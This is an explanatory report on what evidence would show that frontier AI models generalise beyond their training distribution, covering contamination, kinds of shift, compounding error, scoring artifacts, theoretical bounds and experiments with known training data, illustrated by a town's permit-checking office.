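# Evidence that would show frontier models generalise beyond their training distribution

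## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

In machine learning, a model generalises when it succeeds on cases that were not part of its training. A model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs generalises a little when it correctly sorts a new photograph, and would generalise much further if it could sort drawings. The large models behind today's chatbots and software agents are trained on an enormous range of text and then on many kinds of task, so it is harder to say what would count as new to them.

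Suppose a town's building officers check permit applications against the local code, and the town wants to know whether an AI model could do the first check. The model scores well on published tests of law, science and programming. None of those tests contains the town's code or forms, and nobody has tried the model on the job, so the town has to predict how well it will do.

The published tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The training distribution is the range of data and tasks the model learned from, with their relative frequencies. It might include a great deal of case law, some building codes and very few small-town permit applications. A distribution shift is any difference between that mixture and the tasks the model gets later. Held-out tasks are ones that no developer or model has seen before the trial. The town could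 use two hundred old applications that have never left its files. The model will also work inside a harness (or "scaffold"), the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The harness affects the score, so the town's prediction has to cover the model and the harness together.

Secrecy matters because test items or close equivalents can end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) warns evaluators in *Best Practice* that a system trained on a benchmark's contents, or merely on its format, may score higher than it would on unseen material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it. One remedy is for a third party to hold the data, as the US National Institute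 of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to do in July 2026. Under its *AI Technology Evaluation* road map (2026), data owners submit a dataset that other participants cannot see, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. It started with three tests and results from a single model.

### New samples and new sources

If the model had learned from ten thousand of this town's past applications, handling the next one would be ordinary generalisation to a new sample from the same source. Even in such cases, test scores need careful interpretation. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, from generalised accuracy, the share it would be expected to answer correctly across the wider set of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample,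 so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly across the wider set.

The town's actual problem is harder, since its applications come from a different source. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the difference as an equation. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of tasks in use, and R a model's average error. Then

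R(Q) = R(P) + Δ

where Δ is the price of moving from P to Q. The equation is true by definition, as Δ is simply whatever remains. Its use is to show what classical theory leaves out: that theory says how well results on a finite sample from P predict R(P), and is silent on Δ. Zhao gives three reasons why Δ may be large. The new tasks may lie where there were no training data, the right answers may follow a different rule, or the model may have relied on a shortcut. If tidy drawings nearly always belonged to lawful buildings in the training data, a model could learn to approve tidy drawings.

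Zhao proves that a model cannot be guaranteed to give right answers on tasks that are entirely absent from its training data. Two possible worlds could have opposite right answers on a set of tasks that occurs only in use, yet agree on every other task. The training data would look the same in both worlds, so the learner would produce the same model, which would give wrong answers on that set in at least one of them. A model can still do well on unfamiliar tasks that share enough structure with familiar ones, since the right answers to real tasks are not assigned at random. Testing is needed to find out how much structure the tasks share and whether the model has learned it.

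### Six kinds of shift

| Kind of shift | What differs from the training data | In the permit office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wording | The phrasing, while the substance stays | An applicant calls a garage "a roof for the van" |
| New facts or dates | Information that the answer depends on | The town raised its height limit last month |
| New combinations of known parts | The pairing of familiar elements | Flood rules and heritage rules both apply to one house |
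| Greater length or difficulty | The amount of material or the number of steps | A hospital's application runs to 900 pages |
| New rules | How the facts determine the answer | The town measures height from the street, not from the foot of the wall |
| A new kind of task | What the model has to do | Two neighbours want the model to settle their dispute |

New wording looks like the mildest of these. In the blog post *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 observes that current models answer correctly despite novel phrasing and misspellings. Yet *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) reports strong fluctuations in performance when simple problems were varied without changing their structure or difficulty, even in models that reason at length before they answer. Both can be right, since a model may cope with most rewordings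 and still be erratic on particular problems.

Facts can be new to a model without being recent. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Their accuracy on questions about a small town's customs may well be closer to the figure for Ethiopia.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) has a clean design for testing new combinations. Its artificial training sequences place facts inside templates, and the experimenters hold back certain pairings of template and fact for testing, so the model must join two things it knows separately. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, similarly tests combinations of methods. For example, a problem may require both greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials. *OMEGA* also tests harder problems of a familiar type, and problems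 that need a different way of thinking. A model might practise counting the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by going through the cases, and then face a counting problem that can be solved only by arguing in reverse.

A model can generalise under one kind of shift and fail under another. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* trained models to find shortest paths on maps. The models transferred well to maps they had never seen, but consistently failed when the routes were longer than those in training. Averaging the two scores into one "out of distribution" result would hide this difference.

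### Why "outside the training data" is a matter of degree

All of this assumes knowledge of what the model trained on, which outsiders lack for most frontier models. Developers publish little about their data, and the data are so vast that even a full copy would be hard to search for everything that resembles a given task, including paraphrases. Training also happens in stages. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) points out that a shift can occur between pretraining, the broad first stage, and fine-tuning, the narrower later one, or between either stage and the test. For example, permit applications might be common in the pretraining text but absent from the fine-tuning tasks.

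Researchers have two ways round this, and neither is fully satisfactory. One is to train a model from scratch on simple data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly unfamiliar data are hard to define for heavily pretrained models, so it proposes doing this with TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories with essentially no typos. The experimenters then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. They know that typos are new to this model, and they control how many words contain one. Nobody outside a frontier developer has that control over a frontier model.

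The other way is to use open models as a proxy for closed ones. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, measured how much the content of a set of unusual images overlapped with the training data of open models. It concluded with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have an overlap of no more than 5%, and assumed the same of closed models. That assumption depends on closed developers having gathered similar data, but they have the most money to gather more.

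Even complete records would not always show whether a task is new, because that depends on how one describes the task. This town's applications can correctly be described as "applications under this code", which makes them new, or as "documents to check against written rules", which makes them entirely familiar.

For such reasons several writers have given up the sharp boundary. Generalisation is "a continuous spectrum" for shash42, who means by it how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. For each type of task, divide its frequency in the test by its frequency in training, and call the largest of these ratios K. Then

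error on the test tasks ≤ K × error on the training tasks.

Suppose permit checks make up one in 1,000 training tasks and one in 10 test tasks, so that K is 100. A model that errs on one in 2,000 training tasks could then err on as many as 5% of test tasks. This would happen if all its training errors were on permit checks, because it would then get half of the permit checks wrong, and they make up a tenth of the test. A low average error in training can therefore hide a high error rate on a rare task.

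The inequality sets a worst-case limit, and a model may do far better. As permit checks become rarer in training, K rises and the limit becomes less informative. If training includes no permit checks, K is infinite and Zhao's impossibility result applies. Giving rare tasks a larger share of the training mixture slows the rise in K but somewhat reduces accuracy on common tasks.

### Three hypotheses

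People who accept all of the above still disagree about what frontier models have learned. The hypothesis of broad skill is that training on enough varied material has given them general methods that work on tasks unlike the training data. The most striking evidence for this comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This is the conjecture that the running time of any algorithm for certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. Nobody had a disproof before then, so the training data could not have contained one. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could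 not do.

A model that only repeated stored answers could not produce a new proof. But a new proof is weaker evidence about how models would perform in permit offices, because each of its steps may use a technique with many examples in the literature, and because developers can give models endless practice in mathematics and check the answers automatically.

The hypothesis of local skill holds that a model succeeds mainly near examples it has trained on, and looks general because the examples cover so much. Andrew Ng gives a moderate version in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He writes that developers may have to find or generate large amounts of data to make a model good at a niche of healthcare or finance. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. People generalise to a wider range of tasks from far less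 practice. Ng accepts that the models do generalise to some extent, and he expects this piecemeal work to keep progress fast.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports results that fit this view. The study trained models to write short programs and measured how far each test problem was from its nearest training example. On a broad test set with no deliberate shift, solved and failed problems were about equally close to the training data. Under deliberate shifts, the solved problems tended to be closer than the failed ones. Larger models did better in every setting, so if a model can only handle problems within some distance of its training data, that distance is not fixed.

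A model can also learn the job while doing it. It may begin badly in the permit office, read the officers' corrections to its first thirty reports and do well on the next thirty, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Zhao compares the examples in a prompt to a tiny dataset from the new source. The examples help if they reveal the right rule and mislead if they are unrepresentative.

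A small experiment shows how much this ability can depend on the breadth of earlier training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer linear functions from examples in a prompt. Each function can be pictured as a direction on a sphere, and training included only directions within a certain angle of one pole, where 180 degrees would cover the whole sphere. Networks trained on a narrow range did poorly on directions far outside it. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, they did well in every direction, including those left out of training. Linear functions are a simple, uniform set of tasks, and no one knows how broad training would need to be to produce the same result for office work.

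These hypotheses are compatible. In *Rules-and-facts model for simultaneous generalization and memorization in neural networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) work out when a network with spare capacity can learn a rule and memorise its exceptions at the same time. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* followed two families of open models through training and found that they switched between parroting and more general behaviour. Larger models did the same on harder tasks.

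The balance may also differ by domain. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics but one below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both. Uneven scores alone do not show what causes the unevenness, and a weakness in one generation of models may be gone in the next.

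Generalisation matters to forecasters because a prediction from a benchmark trend assumes both that scores will keep rising and that higher scores will bring better work outside the test. The first assumption can be well founded even if the second is a guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even if benchmark results were easy to predict, their real-world effects would remain highly uncertain. It also notes that experts disagree about whether gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming.

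The evidence that the official at the town hall needs depends on which hypothesis is right. If the model's skill is broad, its published scores are a fair guide to how well it will check permits. If the skill is local, the official needs to know whether the developer trained the model on anything close to permit checking, which the developer may not disclose. If the model learns during the task, its score on the first morning matters less than how quickly it improves over a few weeks of corrections.

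## What the shape of a decline can and cannot show

An obvious way to choose between these hypotheses is to give a model tasks that resemble its training data less and less, and track how its score falls. Plotting the results gives a degradation curve, with performance on the vertical axis and some stated measure of the tasks' distance from the training data, or of their length or difficulty, on the horizontal axis. The town might start with applications under a building code that hundreds of towns share, then use its own code, and finally use one invented for the test.

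A curve of score against distance from the most familiar tasks has a starting level (the score on those tasks) and a slope (how much the score falls with each step away from them). It may also have a break, where the fall suddenly steepens. A collapse is a break that takes the score to near zero, or to the level of guessing, over a small part of the curve. In a gradual decline, the score falls by similar amounts over equal steps. The spread is how much scores differ among tasks at the same distance, and a plot of averages does not show it.

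*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model that reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles become more complex, while a model that matches patterns should fail abruptly. The intuition is that a general method keeps working on unfamiliar tasks, whereas memorised examples help only with tasks that resemble them. The table extends this intuition to all four features, with distance from the training data on the horizontal axis.

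| Feature | Broad skill | Local skill | Learning during the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level | High | Equally high | Possibly low on first attempts |
| Slope | Shallow, if the tasks are equally hard | Steep | Shallower after feedback than before it |
| Break | None that unfamiliarity alone explains | Likely where the training examples run out | Fades with practice, if the feedback is informative |
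| Spread | Small among equally hard tasks | Wide: near-perfect beside near-zero | Wide at first, then narrower |

The starting level does not distinguish broad skill from local skill, and it is the only feature an ordinary benchmark score measures. The other rows are tendencies with exceptions. For example, suppose a model with purely local skill solves every task that has a close counterpart in its training data and fails the rest. If the share of tasks with a counterpart shrinks from 90% to 70% to 50% along the horizontal axis, the model's average score declines gradually. The score of a model with broad skill can also collapse, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

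### How steady reliability produces a collapse

Suppose a task takes n steps, one mistake ruins the result, and a model gets each step right with probability p regardless of what came before. Its chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

If the model has a probability p = 0.99 of getting each step right, it completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and under 1% of 500-step tasks. Someone who tested it only at 10 and 500 steps would see it complete most of the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, even though it is exactly as accurate at the last step as at the first.

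Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the success rate that defines a model's time horizon, a per-step reliability of 99% gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. This tenfold increase comes from an improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a benchmark of single steps.

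The choice of horizontal axis can make the fall look even sharper. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles Utsho and colleagues use, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly would solve 97% of five-disk puzzles, 60% of nine-disk puzzles and under 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Utsho and colleagues give the formula behind these figures and say it leads to a sharp collapse. That undermines their hypothesis, because a model that applied the right method with one slip per thousand moves would count as a pattern matcher. They also define the collapse threshold as the complexity at which accuracy falls fastest, and almost any falling curve has such a point.

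A better question is whether performance falls faster than pⁿ predicts. This is easy to check, because if reliability per step is constant, doubling a task's length should square the success rate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks at several lengths. In one task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight links. Squaring that predicts 76% for sixteen links, but the model managed 13%. Across all 36 pairings of model and task, a constant-reliability curve fitted better than a straight line or a cliff in 28. In the other eight, a cliff fitted best, with strong models staying near-perfect up to some length and then failing. These models are all well behind today's frontier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, though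 the squaring check can be used on any model.

Accuracy that falls faster than pⁿ does not necessarily mean that the model has moved beyond its training distribution. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. The sum at turn 100 is no harder than the sum at turn 1, yet accuracy per turn fell. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that length has a separate effect. Past errors affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones, but did not affect models that reason at length before answering.

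The harness can cause a break too. It often compresses an agent's record of its work when the record grows too long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes how this can silently erase safety constraints that the agent received at the start. In the permit office, compression around page 300 might remove the instruction to check every site against the flood map. The model would then miss every flood problem from that page on, and a plot of its performance against page number would show a sharp drop that a different compression setting would remove.

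### What an average conceals

A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at half the tasks and on none at the other half averages 45%, the same as a model that succeeds on 45% of attempts at every task. The town could use the first model safely if it could tell the two kinds of application apart, but it could hardly use the second at all.

Averaging can also make many sudden collapses look like one gradual decline. Suppose the model's success on garages collapses at the second step away from familiar codes, on shops at the fourth and on hospitals at the sixth. The average over all buildings then declines gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found the same effect with improvement. A model's average error fell smoothly during training, but groups of related examples improved abruptly at different times. In three-digit addition,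 for instance, their method picked out the examples that depend on carrying a digit.

Repeated attempts at each task help to show differences between tasks that an average success rate hides. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 61% of a shop's customer-service tasks on a single attempt and 25% of them on all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row. So its chance of success must have varied widely between tasks, with the model almost always completing some and usually failing others.

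In the study's own experiment, ten open models attempted 396 tasks for partial credit. As the tasks grew from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, the score in software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the score in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Averaging the two would suggest a moderate decline that occurred in neither field. However, the contrast does not show that the models' skill is confined to particular fields, because two hours of human work may involve many more dependent steps in one field than in the other.

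### Cliffs that come from the scoring rule

Most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong as a whole. Suppose a permit report has 20 fields and counts as correct only if every field is right. As applications become less familiar, the model's accuracy per field falls from 99% to 95%, 90% and 85%. If errors in different fields are independent, the share of perfect reports falls from 82% to 36%, 12% and 4%. Even when only 4% of reports are perfect, the model fills in an average of 17 of the 20 fields correctly.

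*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the way answers are scored can make "emergent abilities", which small models seem to lack, appear suddenly in larger ones. The same arithmetic applies to scores that fall. If a model gets each token (such as a digit or a fragment of a word) right with probability p, the probability that all L tokens of an answer are right is about p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). When L is large, the first quantity changes sharply with p, while the second changes linearly.

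"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on the scoring rule, using models of the GPT-3 family doing arithmetic. Under exact-match scoring, ability appeared suddenly in the larger models. When the same answers were rescored by counting wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. A bigger test set also showed that the small models, which had seemed to score zero, were slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The paper's predictions assume that errors on different tokens are independent, which is only an approximation, as noted in a footnote, but they resembled the observed curves.

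Multiple-choice scores also depend on how the model rates the wrong options, a complication that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examine in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if three wrong options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 45%. A model might therefore score lower on an unfamiliar test simply because some of the wrong options are more tempting.

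Later researchers found that some jumps in performance remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and compared them by their average error in predicting text. On two sets of exam questions, one English and one Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until this error fell to about 2.2, and improved from there. The turning point remained when the researchers instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct option, which can change gradually.

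*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise objects that tasks such as modular arithmetic still show jumps after a change of metric. It also criticises the numerical test for emergence. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their emergence score would be 8.5, far below the cut-off of 100, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

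*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a third reply. Small models trained on addition, identical except for the random numbers used in training, fell into two clusters when they were tested on longer sums. The clusters also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring threshold had not created them. The average of such runs therefore does not describe a typical model.

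The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right, so a sudden drop under exact-match scoring is weak evidence until someone rescores the same answers with partial credit. The town should keep both scores. A report with one wrong field may be useless to an applicant. In that case, the exact-match score measures what the town cares about, and the partial-credit score helps explain why the exact-match score fell.

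### Unfamiliar or merely harder?

Tasks far from the training data are often harder for everybody. An invented building code may have more exceptions or worse drafting than a real one. If the model scores 92% on applications under the real code and 68% under the invented one, the 24-point drop could come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

Human results can serve as a control. The town could ask officers from elsewhere to check the same applications. If their score falls from 90% to 66%, the invented code is harder, and that accounts for all of the model's decline. If their score falls only from 90% to 86%, the model has lost 20 points more than they have. The comparison is cleaner if the tasks are chosen beforehand so that people do equally well under both codes. Otherwise it depends on where each score started, because a four-point fall multiplies the errors by five when it starts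 from 99% but increases them by only a tenth when it starts from 60%.

The control is imperfect because people have training distributions too. Part of the drop among officers who have used the shared code for years comes from their unfamiliarity with the invented one, so subtracting it makes the model look better than it should. Newcomers who know neither code would be a fairer comparison in that respect, though they may be slow or careless. People and models also find different things difficult. If only the invented code comes with hand-drawn plans, a model that reads drawings badly will do worse for a reason unrelated to the rules. The two sets should therefore use the same kind of document and need about the same number of steps.

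Grading difficulty with weaker models would avoid the expense, but matching tasks by the models' errors would remove the effect that the test is meant to detect. Weaker models are likely to have been trained on similar data, so what is unfamiliar to one will tend to be unfamiliar to the others. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) grades difficulty this way for a different purpose. It sorts test questions by how badly smaller models do on them, and finds that as models grow, performance on the hardest questions first worsens and then improves, while performance on the easiest improves, then worsens, then rises steadily. The two trends can cancel out in the average, so a change in the mix of easy and hard questions can change the shape of a curve.

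### A mathematical limit on error under shift

Theory might seem to offer a way round all this testing. The best-known result is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers decisions with two outcomes, such as approving or refusing a permit. Let S be the source of the training data and T the target, where the model will work. For any decision rule h from a class H of possible rules,

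ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the rule's error rate on the target, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source.

The middle term, ½d, is the largest difference, for any pair of rules in H, between how often they disagree on the old applications and how often they disagree on the new ones. For example, if "approve tidy drawings" and "approve buildings under eight metres" disagree on 5% of the old applications and 30% of the new ones, the gap for that pair is 25 percentage points. When the largest gap is wide, a shortcut such as approving tidy drawings can lead to many more errors on the new applications.

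The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single rule can achieve. It is large when source and target need incompatible decisions. If one town measures height from the street and another from the foot of the wall, and the application does not say which town it is for, no rule can be right in both. A single rule ("apply the attached code") may work in both if the application comes with the town's code attached, and λ can then be small.

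The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the sum of those two rates. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds that on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and target. With a source error of 3%, a largest gap (½d) of 25% and λ at 2%, h would err on at most 30% of the target.

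For a closed model, an outsider can measure none of the three terms:

- The source error requires the training data, with the right answers.
- The divergence requires examples from both places. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate it without any right answers, by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, but the town has only its own applications to offer. It would also have to know the class H. For a large neural network, H is so rich that some pair of rules may agree on nearly all the old data and disagree on nearly all the new. Then ½d is close to 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%.
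- As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, λ usually requires at least some target examples with right answers. A town with enough of those could simply run the model on them and count its mistakes.

Even if the bound's terms were known, it would not predict the shape of a decline. It sets an upper limit on error for each target separately, and both a gradual decline and a collapse can stay within those limits.

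Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, deal with a difficulty that this approach leaves out. A common way to predict performance on a new source is to give more weight to those old examples that resemble the new ones. That corrects only for differences that the measuring model can detect in the text. Two applications may read alike although one comes from a street where, as every local officer knows, the cellars flood. Lin and colleagues therefore add a margin for what is missing:

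worst-case error = adjusted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The analyst can estimate two of the factors from data: σ, which reflects how badly the visible features predict the model's errors, and ν, which grows as the old and new texts overlap less. The other three describe the hidden variables: how much they would improve the prediction of errors (C_Y), how much of the shift they account for (C_D), and how strongly those two influences are correlated (ρ). The analyst cannot estimate these from the data and has to assume a plausible range, for example by leaving out a known variable and seeing how much difference it makes.

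The researchers tested the method on GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems that the model had probably seen in training as the source and altered versions as the target. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both surface changes and changes to the underlying logic, and the error was larger for the logic changes. With a large enough margin for hidden variables, the worst-case figure reached the model's true performance. But the researchers found that margin by using the true performance, which a forecaster does not have. The method also assumes that every kind of text in the target had some chance of appearing in the source, so it does not cover tasks wholly absent from the training data, where Zhao's impossibility result applies.

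### How far a result should move the odds

Since neither theory nor the look of a curve can settle the matter, each result has to count as evidence of some particular strength. The likelihood ratio gives that strength. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

new odds = old odds × P(result | broad skill) / P(result | local skill)

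Suppose the town's test uses an invented code, with applications that people find no harder than ordinary ones, and the model scores within five points of its usual level. Before the test, an analyst had put the probability of this result at 0.8 if the model has broad skill and 0.2 if its skill is local. The result therefore multiplies the odds of broad skill by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of broad skill at 80%, and a sceptic who began at one to four should now be at even odds.

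The two probabilities are judgements, so the analyst should write them down before seeing the result, to avoid adjusting them to fit it. A second test multiplies the odds by four again only if it could have gone wrong independently of the first. If both tests used the same invented code, and that code resembles a real one in the training data, the second success adds very little evidence.

No shape on its own gives a likelihood ratio far from 1, because either hypothesis can produce any of them. Suppose the model's score collapses on long applications under the invented code. With all-or-nothing scoring and no control for length, an analyst might expect this with probability 0.5 under local skill and 0.3 under broad skill, since compounding errors could cause it either way. The ratio is 0.6, which lowers the probability of broad skill from 50% to 38%. Now suppose the collapse remains, perhaps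 with the same curve, when the testers give partial credit, keep the number of steps fixed and use applications on which people do equally well. These controls rule out many of the ways a broadly skilled model could produce the collapse. If its probability is now 0.1 under broad skill and still 0.5 under local skill, the ratio is 0.2, which lowers the probability of broad skill from 50% to 17%.

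## Experiments in which the training data are known

Much of the guesswork in these likelihood ratios comes from not knowing what a model was trained on, so some researchers work with models whose training data they know. They search the data of an open model, train a small model on data they generated themselves, or remove one kind of example from a dataset and train again. Removal gives the cleanest comparison, because if two sets of models differ only in whether they were trained on certain examples, a consistent difference in performance must come from those examples.

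Training a frontier model is too expensive to repeat for an experiment, so most of the language models in such studies have between 62,000 and 14 billion parameters (weights). Frontier models are probably far larger, and a smaller model may fail a test only because of its size.

### Test questions in other words

Contamination is easy to detect when a test question appears in the training data word for word. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which are harder to detect. A training item is a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question, however different the wording. Training on such items is called soft contamination. For example, one question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a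 nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same thing with different names and a different method.

Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They covered all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program converted each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and picked out the pieces closest to each test question. Since texts can be close without being duplicates, a language model then judged whether the candidates were duplicates, checking up to a hundred per question from each dataset, and a stronger model rechecked the matches.

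Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. The true share for CodeForces could be higher, since 99% of the pretraining data went unsearched, but it could also be lower. When the researchers labelled a sample of pairs by hand, they found that the first judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, a hundred checks per question would produce a false match for almost every question, so the accuracy of the count depends heavily on the second model's check. A stricter count considers only the closest item, which was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP questions and 28% of CodeForces questions.

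Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, a process called decontamination, but their filters mostly look for shared strings of characters or words. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found. The most effective one, from OpenAI's GPT-4, looks for matching stretches of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the filters together removed 11% and 0.6%. Olmo's developers had already filtered these data, so the duplicates that were easiest to detect may have been gone. Still, a developer can truthfully report that it decontaminated its data while leaving nearly all semantic duplicates in.

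To find out whether the duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. They call the result shallow generalisation if accuracy rises on the unseen half but not on the control.

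| Benchmark | Extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None | – | 66% | 28% |
| | Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 86% | 86% | 29% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | None | – | 37% | 50% |
| | Exact copies | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| | Paraphrases | 39% | 36% | 49% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | None | – | 46% | 55% |
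| | Exact copies | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

The murder mysteries gave the clearest result. Training on duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, while training on texts that were only similar to the questions barely changed it. On the logic grids, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

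The case for calling these gains shallow depends on three controls, two of which are poor. The control for the mysteries was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would get about 24%. If the questions are far too hard for a model, it could become noticeably better at solving mysteries without any change in its score. The control for the logic grids, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, and practice with logic grids was unlikely to help with those. Spiesberger and colleagues concede both points. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic in the data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training, so the model had already been trained on many of the grids treated as unseen. Olmo's developers have since corrected this. The best-matched control was HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, and it did show transfer to a related benchmark, with semantic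 duplicates raising accuracy from 55% to 67%.

Training on many duplicates is also unrealistic. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They reproduced that rate for the mysteries by putting four duplicates of each seen question into a set of 10,000 ordinary examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after training on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. Because 125 questions each had four duplicates, one example in twenty was a murder mystery, a far larger share than most benchmarks are likely to have in real training data.

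The study therefore gives good evidence that familiarity with a benchmark's type of question can raise scores by ten points or more, and weak evidence that the extra skill is useless elsewhere. The effect varied too much between benchmarks to provide a standard correction for published scores. One partial defence is to write fresh questions after the training data have been collected. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend another, which is to report a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

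### Training from scratch on artificial tasks

A search of the training data can find duplicates of test items but can hardly prove that there are none. When experimenters train a model from scratch on artificial data, they know everything it was trained on.

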